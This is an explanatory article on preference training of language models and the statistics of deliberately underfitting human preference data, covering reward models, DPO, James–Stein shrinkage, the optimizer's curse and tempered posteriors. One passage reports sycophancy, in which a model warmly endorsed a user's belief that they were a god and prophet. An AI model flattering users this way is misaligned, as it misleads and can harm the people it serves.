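# Why deliberately underfitting human preference data may yield better aligned AI policies

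## What does it mean to underfit preference data?

Preference training comes late in the making of a language model, after the model has learned to produce text from a very large body of writing and usually from examples of good answers as well. Developers collect records of which of two responses to the same prompt a person (or a stand-in for one) preferred. They use this preference data to adjust the model so that it gives more probability to responses like the preferred ones. Deliberate underfitting means adjusting the model to match the records less closely than it could. The idea comes from statistics, where an estimate that follows a small and noisy sample less closely can be more accurate. Whether this also holds for human preferences depends on how the records are produced and what is wrong with them.

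### From one comparison to a trained policy

In *Lecture 2* of his course on learning from human feedback, Lambert uses the example of a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that the atmosphere scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B attributes the color to light, the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator picks A. This adds one row to the dataset, containing the prompt, both responses and the choice of A, but not the annotator's reasons.

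Real datasets hold many thousands of such rows. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 comparisons.

The next step turns comparisons into scores. A reward model is a network, usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, and it gives each response a score r. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links scores to choices:

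P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. The chance rises to 73% if A's score is 1 higher and to 88% if it is 2 higher. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls the model deliberately minimal, meaning that one can use it without believing that human values really are single numbers.

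To fit the reward model, developers minimise this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is close to zero when the preferred response scores far above the other, and large when the preferred response scores lower. Minimising the loss amounts to logistic regression on score differences, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model.

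Last comes the language model itself. In this setting researchers call it a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The model as it stood before preference training is the reference policy. Developers train the policy to maximise

expected reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over the trained policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference policy. The unit is the nat, and β, the KL coefficient, is the penalty per nat. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point. Lambert warns in *Lecture 6* that a small β lets the policy over-optimise, which means pushing the learned score past the point where a higher score still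 means a better answer.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, which ties each reward function to one best policy, so they could rewrite the Bradley–Terry model with the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores. Let h(y) stand for the logarithm of how many times more probable training has made response y. The loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO) is then

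loss = −log σ(β·h(preferred) − β·h(rejected))

This is the reward-model loss again, with β·h(y) as the score. Developers fit it straight to the comparisons, with no reinforcement learning in between.

### Fit as a matter of degree

Maximum preference fit is the point at which a policy or reward model fits the recorded preferences as closely as it can without constraints. Suppose ten annotators compare A with B, and seven choose A. The only quantity to fit is the score gap r(A) − r(B), and the loss on the ten labels is lowest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.7, which gives a gap of log(7/3), or about 0.85.

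| Score gap | Chance given to A | Loss on the ten labels | Loss on new labels if 60% of people prefer A | Loss on new labels if 80% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.40 | 60% | 0.633 | 0.673 | 0.593 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.611 | 0.696 | 0.526 |
| 2.00 | 88% | 0.727 | 0.927 | 0.527 |

Seven out of ten labels favoring A is a common result even if only 60% of the population prefers A, since a count at least that high occurs 38% of the time. In that population, maximum fit predicts new choices very slightly worse than a coin toss would, and the underfitted gap of 0.40 predicts them best. If 80% of people prefer A, stopping at 0.40 discards real information. The ten labels can't show which population they came from, so any argument for stopping at 0.40 has to rely on something beyond the labels.

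The effect is more extreme when a pair has only one label. The loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, so the best fit would require an infinite gap, with the model certain that everyone prefers A because one annotator did. A real network shares its parameters across all pairs and cannot fit each one independently, but a large network trained repeatedly on the same comparisons can still move far toward that certainty.

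In DPO, the gap and β together determine how far the policy must shift the reference policy's odds of giving A rather than B. To reach a gap of 0.85, it must multiply those odds by 7/3 when β is 1, and by about 4,800 when β is 0.1, a common setting. Both policies fit the ten labels equally well, but the second is much further from the reference policy.

Developers already commonly stop training reward models before they reach maximum fit. *RLBFF* (2025) trained its Bradley–Terry models for a single epoch (one pass through the data) on the grounds that such models overfit after that, and Lambert also describes one epoch as the usual limit. Ouyang and colleagues found that even one pass caused overfitting when they shuffled all their comparisons together, because each response appeared in several comparisons. Keeping all the comparisons from one prompt in the same batch prevented this and improved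 accuracy on held-out data.

The same paper also gives a reason not to make early stopping a rule. In the earlier stage, where the model learns from example answers, it overfit after one epoch, in the strict sense that its loss on held-out examples got worse. Ouyang and colleagues still trained it for sixteen epochs, because further training raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the answers.

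### How often annotators agree

How much of a preference dataset is worth fitting depends partly on how much annotators agree. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, asked volunteers which of two responses to a Reddit post was more helpful. They used 60 pairs in each of two domains, with three annotators for each. Excluding ties, two annotators agreed 69.3% of the time on engineering questions and 77.2% on cooking questions.

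Some of that agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25 for engineering and 0.30 for cooking. Together with the raw agreement rates, these values imply that chance alone would have produced very roughly 59% agreement for engineering and 67% for cooking. After accounting for chance, the cooking annotators did not agree much more than the engineering ones.

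Other figures fall in or near the same range. Annotators in *TaP* (2025) agreed on close to 80% of 300 sampled pairs, which the paper compares with a usual range of 60–75%. In 2022 the InstructGPT contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of the training data agreed 77.3%. Annotators would agree 70% of the time if, on every pair, 82% of them preferred one response and 18% the other. In this simplified case, nearly one label in five goes against the majority, and a model that reproduced much more than 82% of its training labels would have to be learning individual dissenting votes.

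But some disagreement reflects differing preferences rather than error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, separates label noise from preference ambiguity, where several responses are valid for different people. For example, one user may want the detailed answer that another finds too long. Isolating mistakes requires asking the same person twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ten participants, who judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

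So people agreed with themselves about as often as annotators in the other studies agreed with each other. The comparison is rough because the sample is small, the tasks differ, and a switch to "about the same" counted as inconsistent. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent disagreement between annotators may come from individuals judging inconsistently.

### Three errors that call for different remedies

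Sampling noise is the error in the example of the ten annotators. Even if every label is honest and careful, a small sample can be lopsided. More labels reduce this error. When a population is split 60 to 40, the share observed in ten labels is typically off by 15 percentage points, while the share observed in a thousand is off by about 1.5.

Random mistakes are labels that the annotator would take back on another day. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. If such mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions, they add scatter, which again averages out as labels accumulate. They also shrink the measured gap between two responses, and collecting more labels doesn't correct this. If 80% of people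 truly prefer A and every label has a one-in-five chance of being reversed, the share recorded for A settles at 68%. A model that fits those labels perfectly still ranks A first but underestimates the preference for it. Underfitting reduces the effect of the scatter but makes this underestimate worse.

Systematic error occurs when the labels reward the wrong thing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, for example, that longer answers look more helpful and that a fluent wrong answer is preferred to a hesitant right one. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is another example. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert recalls that after the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the model warmly endorsed a user's feeling of being a god and a prophet. He attributes such behaviour in part to preference data that give too much weight to sounding supportive.

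Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain that shifts in raters' judgement average out as the data grow if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but a persistent shift in one direction remains however much data is collected. They suggest that the strain of distressing annotation work causes such a shift. This is still a hypothesis, but the argument about averaging applies to any bias that raters share.

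*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this contrast by analysing the error in each training step when human labels are scarce and an AI model can supply plenty of cheap ones. With n human labels alone, the mean squared error is v/n, where v is the variance of the human labels. With N AI labels alone, it is B² + w/N, where w is the variance of the AI labels and B is their systematic bias. Going from a thousand AI labels to a million divides w/N by a thousand but leaves B² unchanged. The formula assumes that the human labels are unbiased. If people favour long answers as well, a term like B² belongs in both expressions.

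The statistical case for underfitting rests on arguments about variance, so it applies to sampling noise and random mistakes but not to systematic error. Holding a policy close to its reference may also help when the target is wrong, because the policy moves less far towards it, but that is a separate argument about overoptimisation and needs its own evidence. Lambert likewise distinguishes overfitting, where a model does worse on new examples of the task it trained on, from overoptimisation, where it gets better at a task that was never quite the right one.

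In practice, mistakes can be hard to separate from bias. Ghafouri and colleagues examined a dataset in which people rated prompts for harm on a 100-point scale, and the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this link, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if careless labels do tend to be lenient, treating them as random noise leaves that bias uncorrected.

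The question is whether a policy that stops short of the maximum fit to preference data, and so stays closer to its reference policy, ends up closer to what people want than one that fits the data as closely as possible. One position is that it does, because any set of labels contains some noise, and fitting the labels more closely produces a model "fit more tightly to our measurement error," as Ghafouri and colleagues put it (their own remedy is better measurement). The opposing position is that a policy stopped short has only partly learned its values, and nobody chose which part it would miss.

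## Why can a biased estimate be more accurate than the best-fitting one?

The case for stopping short starts from a piece of algebra about errors. Suppose someone estimates an unknown number from a noisy sample. A different sample would have given a different estimate, so let m be the average of the estimates over all the samples that might have turned up. The error of any one estimate then splits in two:

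estimate − truth = (estimate − m) + (m − truth)

The first bracket changes from sample to sample. The second is the bias, which stays the same. Squaring both sides gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product, and the product averages out to zero because (estimate − m) does. This leaves

average squared error = variance + bias²

where the variance is the average of (estimate − m)². The formula gives no special credit for having zero bias. A method that introduces some bias still comes out ahead if it removes more variance than it adds in squared bias.

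### Shrinking a single estimate

Shrinkage makes this trade by pulling an estimate towards a target, which is a value fixed beforehand. Let v be the variance of an unbiased estimate and d the distance from the truth to the target. Moving the estimate a fraction α of the way to the target multiplies its variance by (1 − α)² and introduces a bias of size αd, so that

average squared error = (1 − α)²v + α²d²

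A pull of 1% removes about 2% of the variance and adds only a ten-thousandth of d², so a small enough pull helps even if the target is badly chosen. Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Optimal Model Averaging* with almost no assumptions about the data, and found that the best fraction is v/(v + d²). Compared with no pull, any pull of less than twice that fraction lowers the error, and any larger pull raises it.

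In the example of ten annotators, seven of whom chose A, a developer who always halves the distance between the recorded share and 50% would estimate 60% instead of 70%. This rule cuts the typical error from about 15 percentage points to 9 if 60% of the population prefers A, but raises it from 13 points to 16 if 80% do. The best pull is 71% of the way to the target in the first population and 15% in the second. Calculating it requires d, which depends on the population share the developer is trying to estimate.

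### Shrinking many estimates at once

In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, found a way around this problem for cases with several unknown numbers. Let there be N of them, μ₁ to μ_N, with one observation z of each. Every observation equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1. The best-fitting estimate of each true value is the observation itself, and the total squared error of these estimates averages N. James and Stein add up the squares of all the observations, call the sum S, and use

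estimate of μᵢ = (1 − (N − 2)/S) × zᵢ

Suppose we estimate N quantities from one observation each, with independent, normally distributed errors of mean zero and variance one. Using the observations themselves as estimates gives an average total squared error of N. The James-Stein estimator instead moves every observation towards zero by the same fraction. If N is at least three, its average total squared error is below N for every possible set of true values. With only one or two quantities, no method can beat the unshrunk estimate everywhere.

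The method works because S indicates how much to shrink. Noise tends to push the observations away from zero, so if D is the sum of the squared true values, S averages D + N. The best single fraction to remove is N/(N + D), by the same reasoning as for one quantity, and (N − 2)/S estimates it from the data. S is fairly stable because it sums many squared observations, any one of which would be too erratic to be a useful guide. The same guarantee holds for shrinking towards any other fixed target, which is done by subtracting the target from the observations first and adding it back afterwards.

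A short proof in Efron (2010), in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, also shows what is wrong with a perfect fit. For any estimation rule in this setting,

average total error = average misfit + 2 × covariance − N

The misfit is the total squared distance between the estimates and the observations. The covariance, summed over the quantities, measures how much each estimate moves with the noise in its own observation. The total error is the misfit plus twice the covariance, minus N. Using the observations themselves as the estimates gives a misfit of zero and a covariance of N, so the total error is N. James–Stein shrinkage raises the misfit by the average of (N − 2)²/S and lowers the covariance by the same amount. Since the covariance counts twice, the total error falls to N minus the average of (N − 2)²/S. Some loss of fit is therefore worth accepting, because following the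 noise adds more error than departing from the data.

### How much the target matters

Suppose the true values of ten quantities lie at a total squared distance of 10 from the target. Without shrinkage, the total squared error averages 10. Halving each estimate's distance from the target cuts the variance to 2.5 and adds 2.5 in squared bias, for a total of 5. No other fixed fraction does better at this distance. *Oracle Inequalities and Nonparametric Function Estimation* (Johnstone, 1998) gives an upper bound on the James–Stein error of 2 + (N − 2)D/(N − 2 + D), where N is the number of quantities and D is the total squared distance. The bound is about 6.4 here, and the exact formula in James and Stein's paper gives 6.2. A correct guess of the fraction therefore produces less error on average than James–Stein, which has to estimate the fraction from the data.

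If the target moves so that the squared distance is 1,000, halving still reduces the variance to 2.5 but adds 250 in squared bias, so the error is 25 times what it would have been without any shrinkage. With S now around 1,010, James–Stein removes less than 1% of each observation, and its error is very slightly below 10.

| Squared distance from the target | No shrinkage | Halving every estimate | James–Stein (at most) |
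|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| 30 | 10 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 252.5 | 9.9 |

James–Stein is safe with any target, but Srinath and Venkataramanan (2016) note in *Cluster-Seeking James-Stein Estimators* that the gain is significant only when the truth lies close to the target. In preference training, the reference policy acts as the target, and the KL coefficient sets how strongly the trained policy is pulled toward it. If the analogy holds, deliberate underfitting helps much only where the reference policy is already close to what people want.

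Halving goes wrong because it fixes the amount of shrinkage without looking at the data. Johnstone's bound implies that the error of James–Stein is never more than 2 above that of the best fixed fraction, whatever the true values are. A difference of 2 is noticeable with ten quantities but trivial with a thousand. A developer who copies a setting for β from an earlier project is like someone who always halves. Trying several settings and comparing the results on fresh human judgements uses data to make the choice, as James–Stein does, but no theorem guarantees the outcome.

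### Where the shrinkage comes from

The James–Stein formula looks less odd from a Bayesian point of view. Suppose the true values themselves come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance A. This distribution is the prior, and Bayes' rule combines it with the observations. The result for each quantity is a posterior distribution, whose mean is

A/(A + 1) × zᵢ

The posterior mean is already a shrunken estimate. If A is 1, for example, the true values vary as much as the noise does, and the posterior mean is half the observation. When A is unknown, statisticians can estimate 1/(A + 1) from the data, because (N − 2)/S averages exactly that value. Substituting (N − 2)/S for 1/(A + 1) in the formula for the posterior mean gives the James–Stein estimator. This approach is called empirical Bayes because it estimates the prior from the same data that the prior is then used to interpret.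 Estimating A adds little error. With ten quantities and A equal to 1, Efron puts the average error at 6, compared with 5 when A is known.

Efron illustrates the method with the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 attempts in the 1970 season. The task was to predict each player's average for the rest of the season, about 370 more attempts. Shrinking all 18 averages towards the group average of .265 cut the total squared error to 28% of what the raw averages gave. The theorem requires normal noise, which these data don't have, but he notes that the effect depends little on that assumption.

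*Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses James–Stein shrinkage in reinforcement learning for language models to estimate each prompt's average reward. Training subtracts this baseline from the reward of each response to make the updates less noisy. The method shrinks only the baseline, towards the average across prompts, so it does not change the goal of training or constrain the policy.

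### The unusual case

The theorem applies only to total error, so the estimate of any single quantity can get worse. Efron simulated ten quantities a thousand times. Nine of the true values lay between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth was 4. Shrinkage improved the estimates of the first nine and reduced the total error from 10.12 to 8.13, but it nearly doubled the error for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04.

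Suppose each of those numbers is the strength of one group's preference for blunt criticism over gentle criticism. Nine groups care little, and the tenth strongly prefers bluntness. Shrinkage improves the estimates for the nine and worsens the estimate for the tenth, but total squared error still falls. Efron writes that statisticians remain cautious about shrinkage partly to protect individual estimates from the "tyranny of the majority".

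He also describes a compromise that limits how far shrinkage can move any one estimate. The best hitter in the baseball data, Roberto Clemente, began the season at .400 and averaged .346 afterwards. James–Stein predicted .294. With a limit of one standard error, the prediction becomes .334, and applying the same limit to all 18 players loses only about 10% of the overall gain. But the limit requires a separate estimate for each case, so it can't protect a minority's preferences when a dataset pools everyone's choices without recording who made them.

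The theorem also assumes that the noise averages to zero, so it does not cover systematic errors, such as raters' shared taste for long answers. Shrinkage could still move the estimates closer to the right values if the target happens to lie in that direction, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

### Choosing the highest estimate

A policy gives more probability to the responses with the highest estimated scores, and this selection introduces an additional error. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and each has an unbiased estimate whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 30 options, it averages about 2, as Muehlhauser (2011) explains in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, using figures from a standard AI textbook. Although each estimate is right on average, the highest is usually one that noise pushed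 up.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The effect weakens when one option is better than the rest, though more slowly than they first thought. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their earlier calculation for three options with unequal true values. When these values lie one standard deviation apart, choosing the option with the highest estimate finds the best one 73% of the time, and the winning estimate is still 0.54 too high on average, rather than the 0.22 originally reported. When they lie two standard deviations apart, this method finds the best option 92% of the time, and the winning estimate is 0.21 too high on average.

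Smith and Winkler's remedy is to replace each estimate with the posterior mean of the true value before choosing. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a fixed true value, but a decision-maker knows the estimate and not the true value. They therefore need the average true value across all the cases that would have produced that estimate, which is by definition the posterior mean. Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean doesn't make that mean too high on average, because the choice depends only on data the mean already takes into account.

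Suppose the true values of three options vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in each estimate has the same standard deviation. The highest estimate then averages 1.20, but that option's true value averages only 0.60. Posterior means halve every estimate, so the highest one averages 0.60, matching the option's average true value.

But halving every estimate leaves their order unchanged, so the decision-maker picks the same option. Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast and not necessarily a bad decision. It leads to bad decisions when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment under Muehlhauser's post gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest reads 60,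 though each of the nine holds 45 coins. Someone who knew that such boxes hold 45 coins, give or take 3, would value the box marked 60 at about 47 and take the certain 50.

The same problem arises if a reward model's scores are less reliable for some kinds of response than for others. A policy optimized as though all the scores were equally reliable will drift towards the responses with the noisiest scores, because those scores include the largest overestimates.

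### If the scores are already right

The Bayesian remedy also raises a serious objection to underfitting the policy. Suppose the reward model's score for each response is the correct posterior mean of what the response is worth to people, given all the preference data. A policy's expected worth is then the sum, over responses, of the policy's probability times the score. The policy that maximises this sum will sometimes choose badly, but no other policy based on the same information can do better on average.

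On this view, holding the policy back discounts the same noise twice. With ten quantities at a squared distance of 10, halving the estimates gave an error of 5, the lowest that any fixed fraction can reach. Halving them again raises it to 6.25. A policy can lose in the same way. Suppose two responses have correct scores of 0.6 and 0.2, and the reference policy gives each half the time. Full maximisation always gives the first response and scores 0.6. A policy trained with a β of 1 gives it only 60% of the time and averages 0.44. That loss of 0.16 brings no gain in accuracy, because the scores were already correct. The fact that some mistakes are much worse than others doesn't justify the loss either, since a correct score would already count those mistakes more heavily.

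The objection is mathematically sound, but nobody has scores like these. The standard loss for a reward model is minimized by the unshrunk estimate, which is an infinite score gap for a pair with one label. The posterior mean under any reasonable prior would be modest. Training for a single epoch restrains the model somewhat, but nobody has matched the amount of restraint to the noise.

Building a Bayesian reward model is difficult because a proper adjustment requires understanding "the degree of uncertainty in these estimates and in the true values", as Smith and Winkler warn in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. Suppose a developer believes that the noise has the same standard deviation as the true values, when it is really twice as large. Among 30 options, the winner's supposed posterior mean averages 2.3 but its true value averages only 0.9, so the winner is still overestimated because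 the developer assumed too little noise.

The data can provide part of the calibration. In 2007, Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu addressed the curse with hierarchical Bayes, which estimates the prior and the individual values together, much as James–Stein does. Applied to preferences, such a method could use repeated labels to estimate how much annotators' labels vary. It could not detect an error that all annotators share, because that error would not increase the variation.

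Restraining the policy improves its choices only if some scores are less reliable than others and the restraint penalises the less reliable ones most. Poor calibration alone does not justify it, because if all the scores were too high by the same factor, maximising them would still find the best response. Suppose a familiar response has an estimate of 1.0 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one has an estimate of 1.5 with a noise standard deviation of 2. If true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise is also normal, the correct posterior means are 0.8 and 0.3. A reward model that assumes a noise standard deviation of 0.5 for both gives 0.8 and 1.2, so maximising its scores selects the worse response. A penalty on responses that the reference policy rarely gives can correct this mistake.

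The reply therefore depends on whether scores become less reliable as a policy moves away from its reference. This is plausible when annotators have mostly compared responses from the reference policy or a similar model, but it varies by dataset and does not follow from the theorem. Where it is false, a developer who doubts the scores would do better to correct them, for instance by giving the labels less weight in the Bayesian update (a tempered posterior), and then to maximise the corrected scores without further restraint.

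## When should the evidence in the data be discounted?

A Bayesian update multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the unknown quantity. To give the labels less weight, a developer can raise the likelihood to a power η before multiplying:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". It is used here because the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians also call the result a power posterior. It is the ordinary Bayesian posterior when η = 1 and equals the prior when η = 0, since the data then have no effect. A very large η brings the posterior close to maximum fit.

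Take the ten annotators again, seven of whom chose A. Suppose the developer's prior about the share of people who prefer A carries the weight of ten imaginary labels, five for each response. The mean of the tempered posterior is then

(5 + 7η) / (10 + 10η)

Ordinary Bayesian updating gives 60%. An η of 0.5 counts each label as half a label and gives 57%, as if the developer had five labels with 3.5 of them for A. An η of 2 counts each label twice and gives 63%.

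Normally distributed noise works the same way. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, take n observations with average x̄ and noise variance σ², and a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The tempered posterior mean is

nη / (σ² + nη) × x̄

η appears only in the product nη, so halving η has the same effect as halving the number of observations while keeping their average the same. Lowering η shrinks the estimate towards the prior mean, as a James–Stein estimate shrinks towards its target, except that somebody has to choose η.

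### When labels carry less information than the model assumes

If the prior and the likelihood are both right, ordinary Bayes predicts best on average, and discounting wastes data. The argument for an η below 1 is that the likelihood can overstate the evidence. For example, if a file lists each of ten labels twice, ordinary Bayes counts twenty labels, and an η of 0.5 corrects the error exactly. Preference datasets have a milder version of this problem. Ranking nine responses produces 36 comparisons, but they all come from one person in one sitting, so they provide less evidence than 36 independent judgements.

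Understating the noise has a similar effect. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, consider a model that assumes noise with standard deviation σ when the real noise has standard deviation σ*. The right η is (σ/σ*)². A developer who assumes half the true standard deviation therefore needs an η of 1/4. In the earlier example with 30 options, this η would correct the winner's posterior mean from 2.3 to its true average of 0.9.

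Ordinary Bayes can also become very confident when every candidate is wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes a model that allows a coin's chance of heads to be either 20% or 80%. If the coin is fair, the two candidates are equally wrong. But after 100 tosses with 55 heads, the posterior favours 80% by about a million to one, and a fair coin produces a split at least that uneven 37% of the time. Discounting the evidence with an η of 0.1 would leave 80% in the lead but reduce the odds to 4 to 1.

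### A regression that ordinary Bayes gets wrong

Grünwald and van Ommen mainly study a less contrived failure, in which ordinary Bayes overfits even though the model contains the right answer. The task is to learn a curve from 100 points, and the true curve is a flat line at zero. A coin toss determines how each point is generated. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1 and y is noise around zero. On tails, x and y are both exactly zero.

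The model includes polynomials up to degree 50, and its only mistake is to assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere. The flat line is among the candidates, the prior gives it substantial weight, and the fifty or so noiseless points lie exactly on it. Ordinary Bayes still produces a curve that wiggles to follow the noise, though less wildly than the best-fitting curve, even though the noiseless points should make the problem easier.

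In a companion experiment with 50 candidate predictors, only four of which mattered, the squared error was about three times that of the best available model until roughly the hundredth observation. With 100 candidate predictors, recovery took longer. When the noise really was constant, ordinary Bayes did very well in both versions.

The failure occurs because a Bayesian prediction averages over many curves. When complicated curves nearly agree at x = 0 but diverge elsewhere, their average is precise at x = 0 and vague everywhere else. No single curve can match this pattern, because each has the same noise level at every x. The average therefore assigns higher probabilities to the data than the flat line does, even though the curves in it are worse estimates. By about the ninetieth observation, the average led the best single curve by a margin that had a probability below e^(−30) under the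 model and prior.

Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm tests a range of values for η, here from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it repeatedly computes the tempered posterior from the observations so far and scores it on the next one. The score is the expected log loss of a single curve drawn at random from the posterior, and SafeBayes chooses the η with the lowest total. The more obvious score, the log loss of the averaged prediction, leads to an η close to 1 because it favors the averaging that causes the problem. A single curve has constant noise and can't benefit from this averaging.

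In the polynomial example, SafeBayes settled on an η of about 0.4. This gave the prior's preference for simple curves enough weight to keep the model from fitting the noise, and the resulting curve predicted very well. Ordinary Bayes also predicted very well when trained on the noisy points alone. A rough calculation gives a similar η. Half the points have no noise, so the single variance that fits best overall is half the variance of the noisy points. Wu and Martin's ratio therefore gives an η of 1/2 for the noisy points, which carry all the information about the curve away from zero. Ordinary Bayes also learns the variance from the data and tends to underestimate it while overfitting, so a value slightly below 1/2 is unsurprising.

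Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their setup "evilly", and they left open how often real data behave this way. De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues partly answered this in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2020). They built a second example with wave-shaped curves and a different prior, where an η of 0.25 worked well, and found two real datasets on which tempering clearly beat ordinary Bayes.

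Their analysis relies on a condition for how small η must be. For each candidate, subtract the log loss of the best candidate from its own log loss to get the excess loss. The condition is that, for some value η̄,

average of exp(−η̄ × excess loss) ≤ 1 for every candidate

This condition limits how often, and by how much, a bad candidate can beat the best one by luck. If it holds, then for any η below η̄ the posterior concentrates around the best candidate as data accumulate, as long as the prior gives enough weight to candidates near it. If the model is correct, the condition holds with η̄ = 1. De Heide and colleagues proved that it holds for some η̄ above zero in a broad family of regression models with the wrong noise, provided that extreme outcomes are exponentially rare.

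Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson justified discounting differently in 2019. Ordinary Bayesian inference conditions on the model having generated exactly the observed data. Their coarsened posterior conditions only on the model having generated something close to the observed data, which allows for small errors of any kind. It never becomes certain, however much data arrives. A power posterior with exponent α/(α + n), where n is the number of labels, approximates it. With α = 100, a thousand labels count as 91 and a million count as just under 100.

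### The reverse finding in neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights and predicts by averaging over networks drawn from that distribution. Researchers who study these networks describe tempering with a temperature T. When T applies only to the likelihood, η = 1/T. A "cold" posterior, with T below 1, therefore has an η above 1 and overweights the data.

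Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that cold posteriors classified images better than the ordinary posterior, which did worse than even a single conventionally trained network. They named this the cold posterior effect. Their checks suggested that the sampling method was accurate enough. They suspected that the prior caused the effect, but they did not settle the question.

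Many of these experiments apply T to the prior as well. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek et al., 2024) points out that cooling a normal prior multiplies its variance by T. A temperature of 0.5 therefore doubles the weight of the data but also halves the prior variance, so the posterior's peak stays in place and only the spread around it narrows. An improvement from this kind of cooling shows that the ordinary posterior was too spread out, but not that the data deserved more weight relative to the prior. However, *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2024) notes in its review of the field that the effect also appears when only the likelihood is cooled.

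In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) reached near-optimal performance without cold posteriors. They concluded that the cold posterior effect was largely an artifact of data augmentation, the practice of training on flipped, cropped or otherwise altered copies of each image. Augmentation probably contributes, but later experiments found the effect without it, so it can't be the whole cause.

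Laurence Aitchison's explanation is that the makers of standard image datasets screen out ambiguous examples, which makes the remaining labels more reliable than the usual likelihood assumes. If a dataset keeps an image only when three people independently gave it the same label, the one recorded label stands for three, so an η of 3 would weight it correctly. This is the opposite of the correction for duplicated labels. The same could happen with preference data if a developer keeps only the pairs on which several annotators agreed.

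The evidence on poor priors is mixed. *Priors Matter* (Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) found a cold posterior effect in deep Q-learning, where a network learns the value of actions by trial and error. Trained networks had more large weights than the usual normal prior allows for, and a prior with heavier tails improved performance. The usual likelihood was also wrong, because the errors were not normally distributed.

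But Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared up to four simple families of priors on three image datasets and saw little difference between them. They cooled prior and likelihood together, lowering T from 1 to one ten-millionth. The choice among seven methods of approximating the posterior mattered more. Methods that treat every weight as independent showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, possibly because they make predictions too uncertain and cooling compensates. Methods that train several networks and push them apart showed a weaker effect. The study counts against the simple version of the poor-prior explanation, but they held each prior's settings fixed and did not test priors designed for a particular network.

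Zhang and three co-authors found that all these explanations must involve underfitting by the ordinary posterior. Their training loss is the average log loss, on the training data, of networks drawn from the posterior. As η rises, this loss changes at a rate equal to minus a variance, so it can only fall or stay level. A cold posterior effect means that the loss on new data also falls as η rises above 1. The ordinary posterior therefore underfits, meaning that both losses improve when η is raised above 1.

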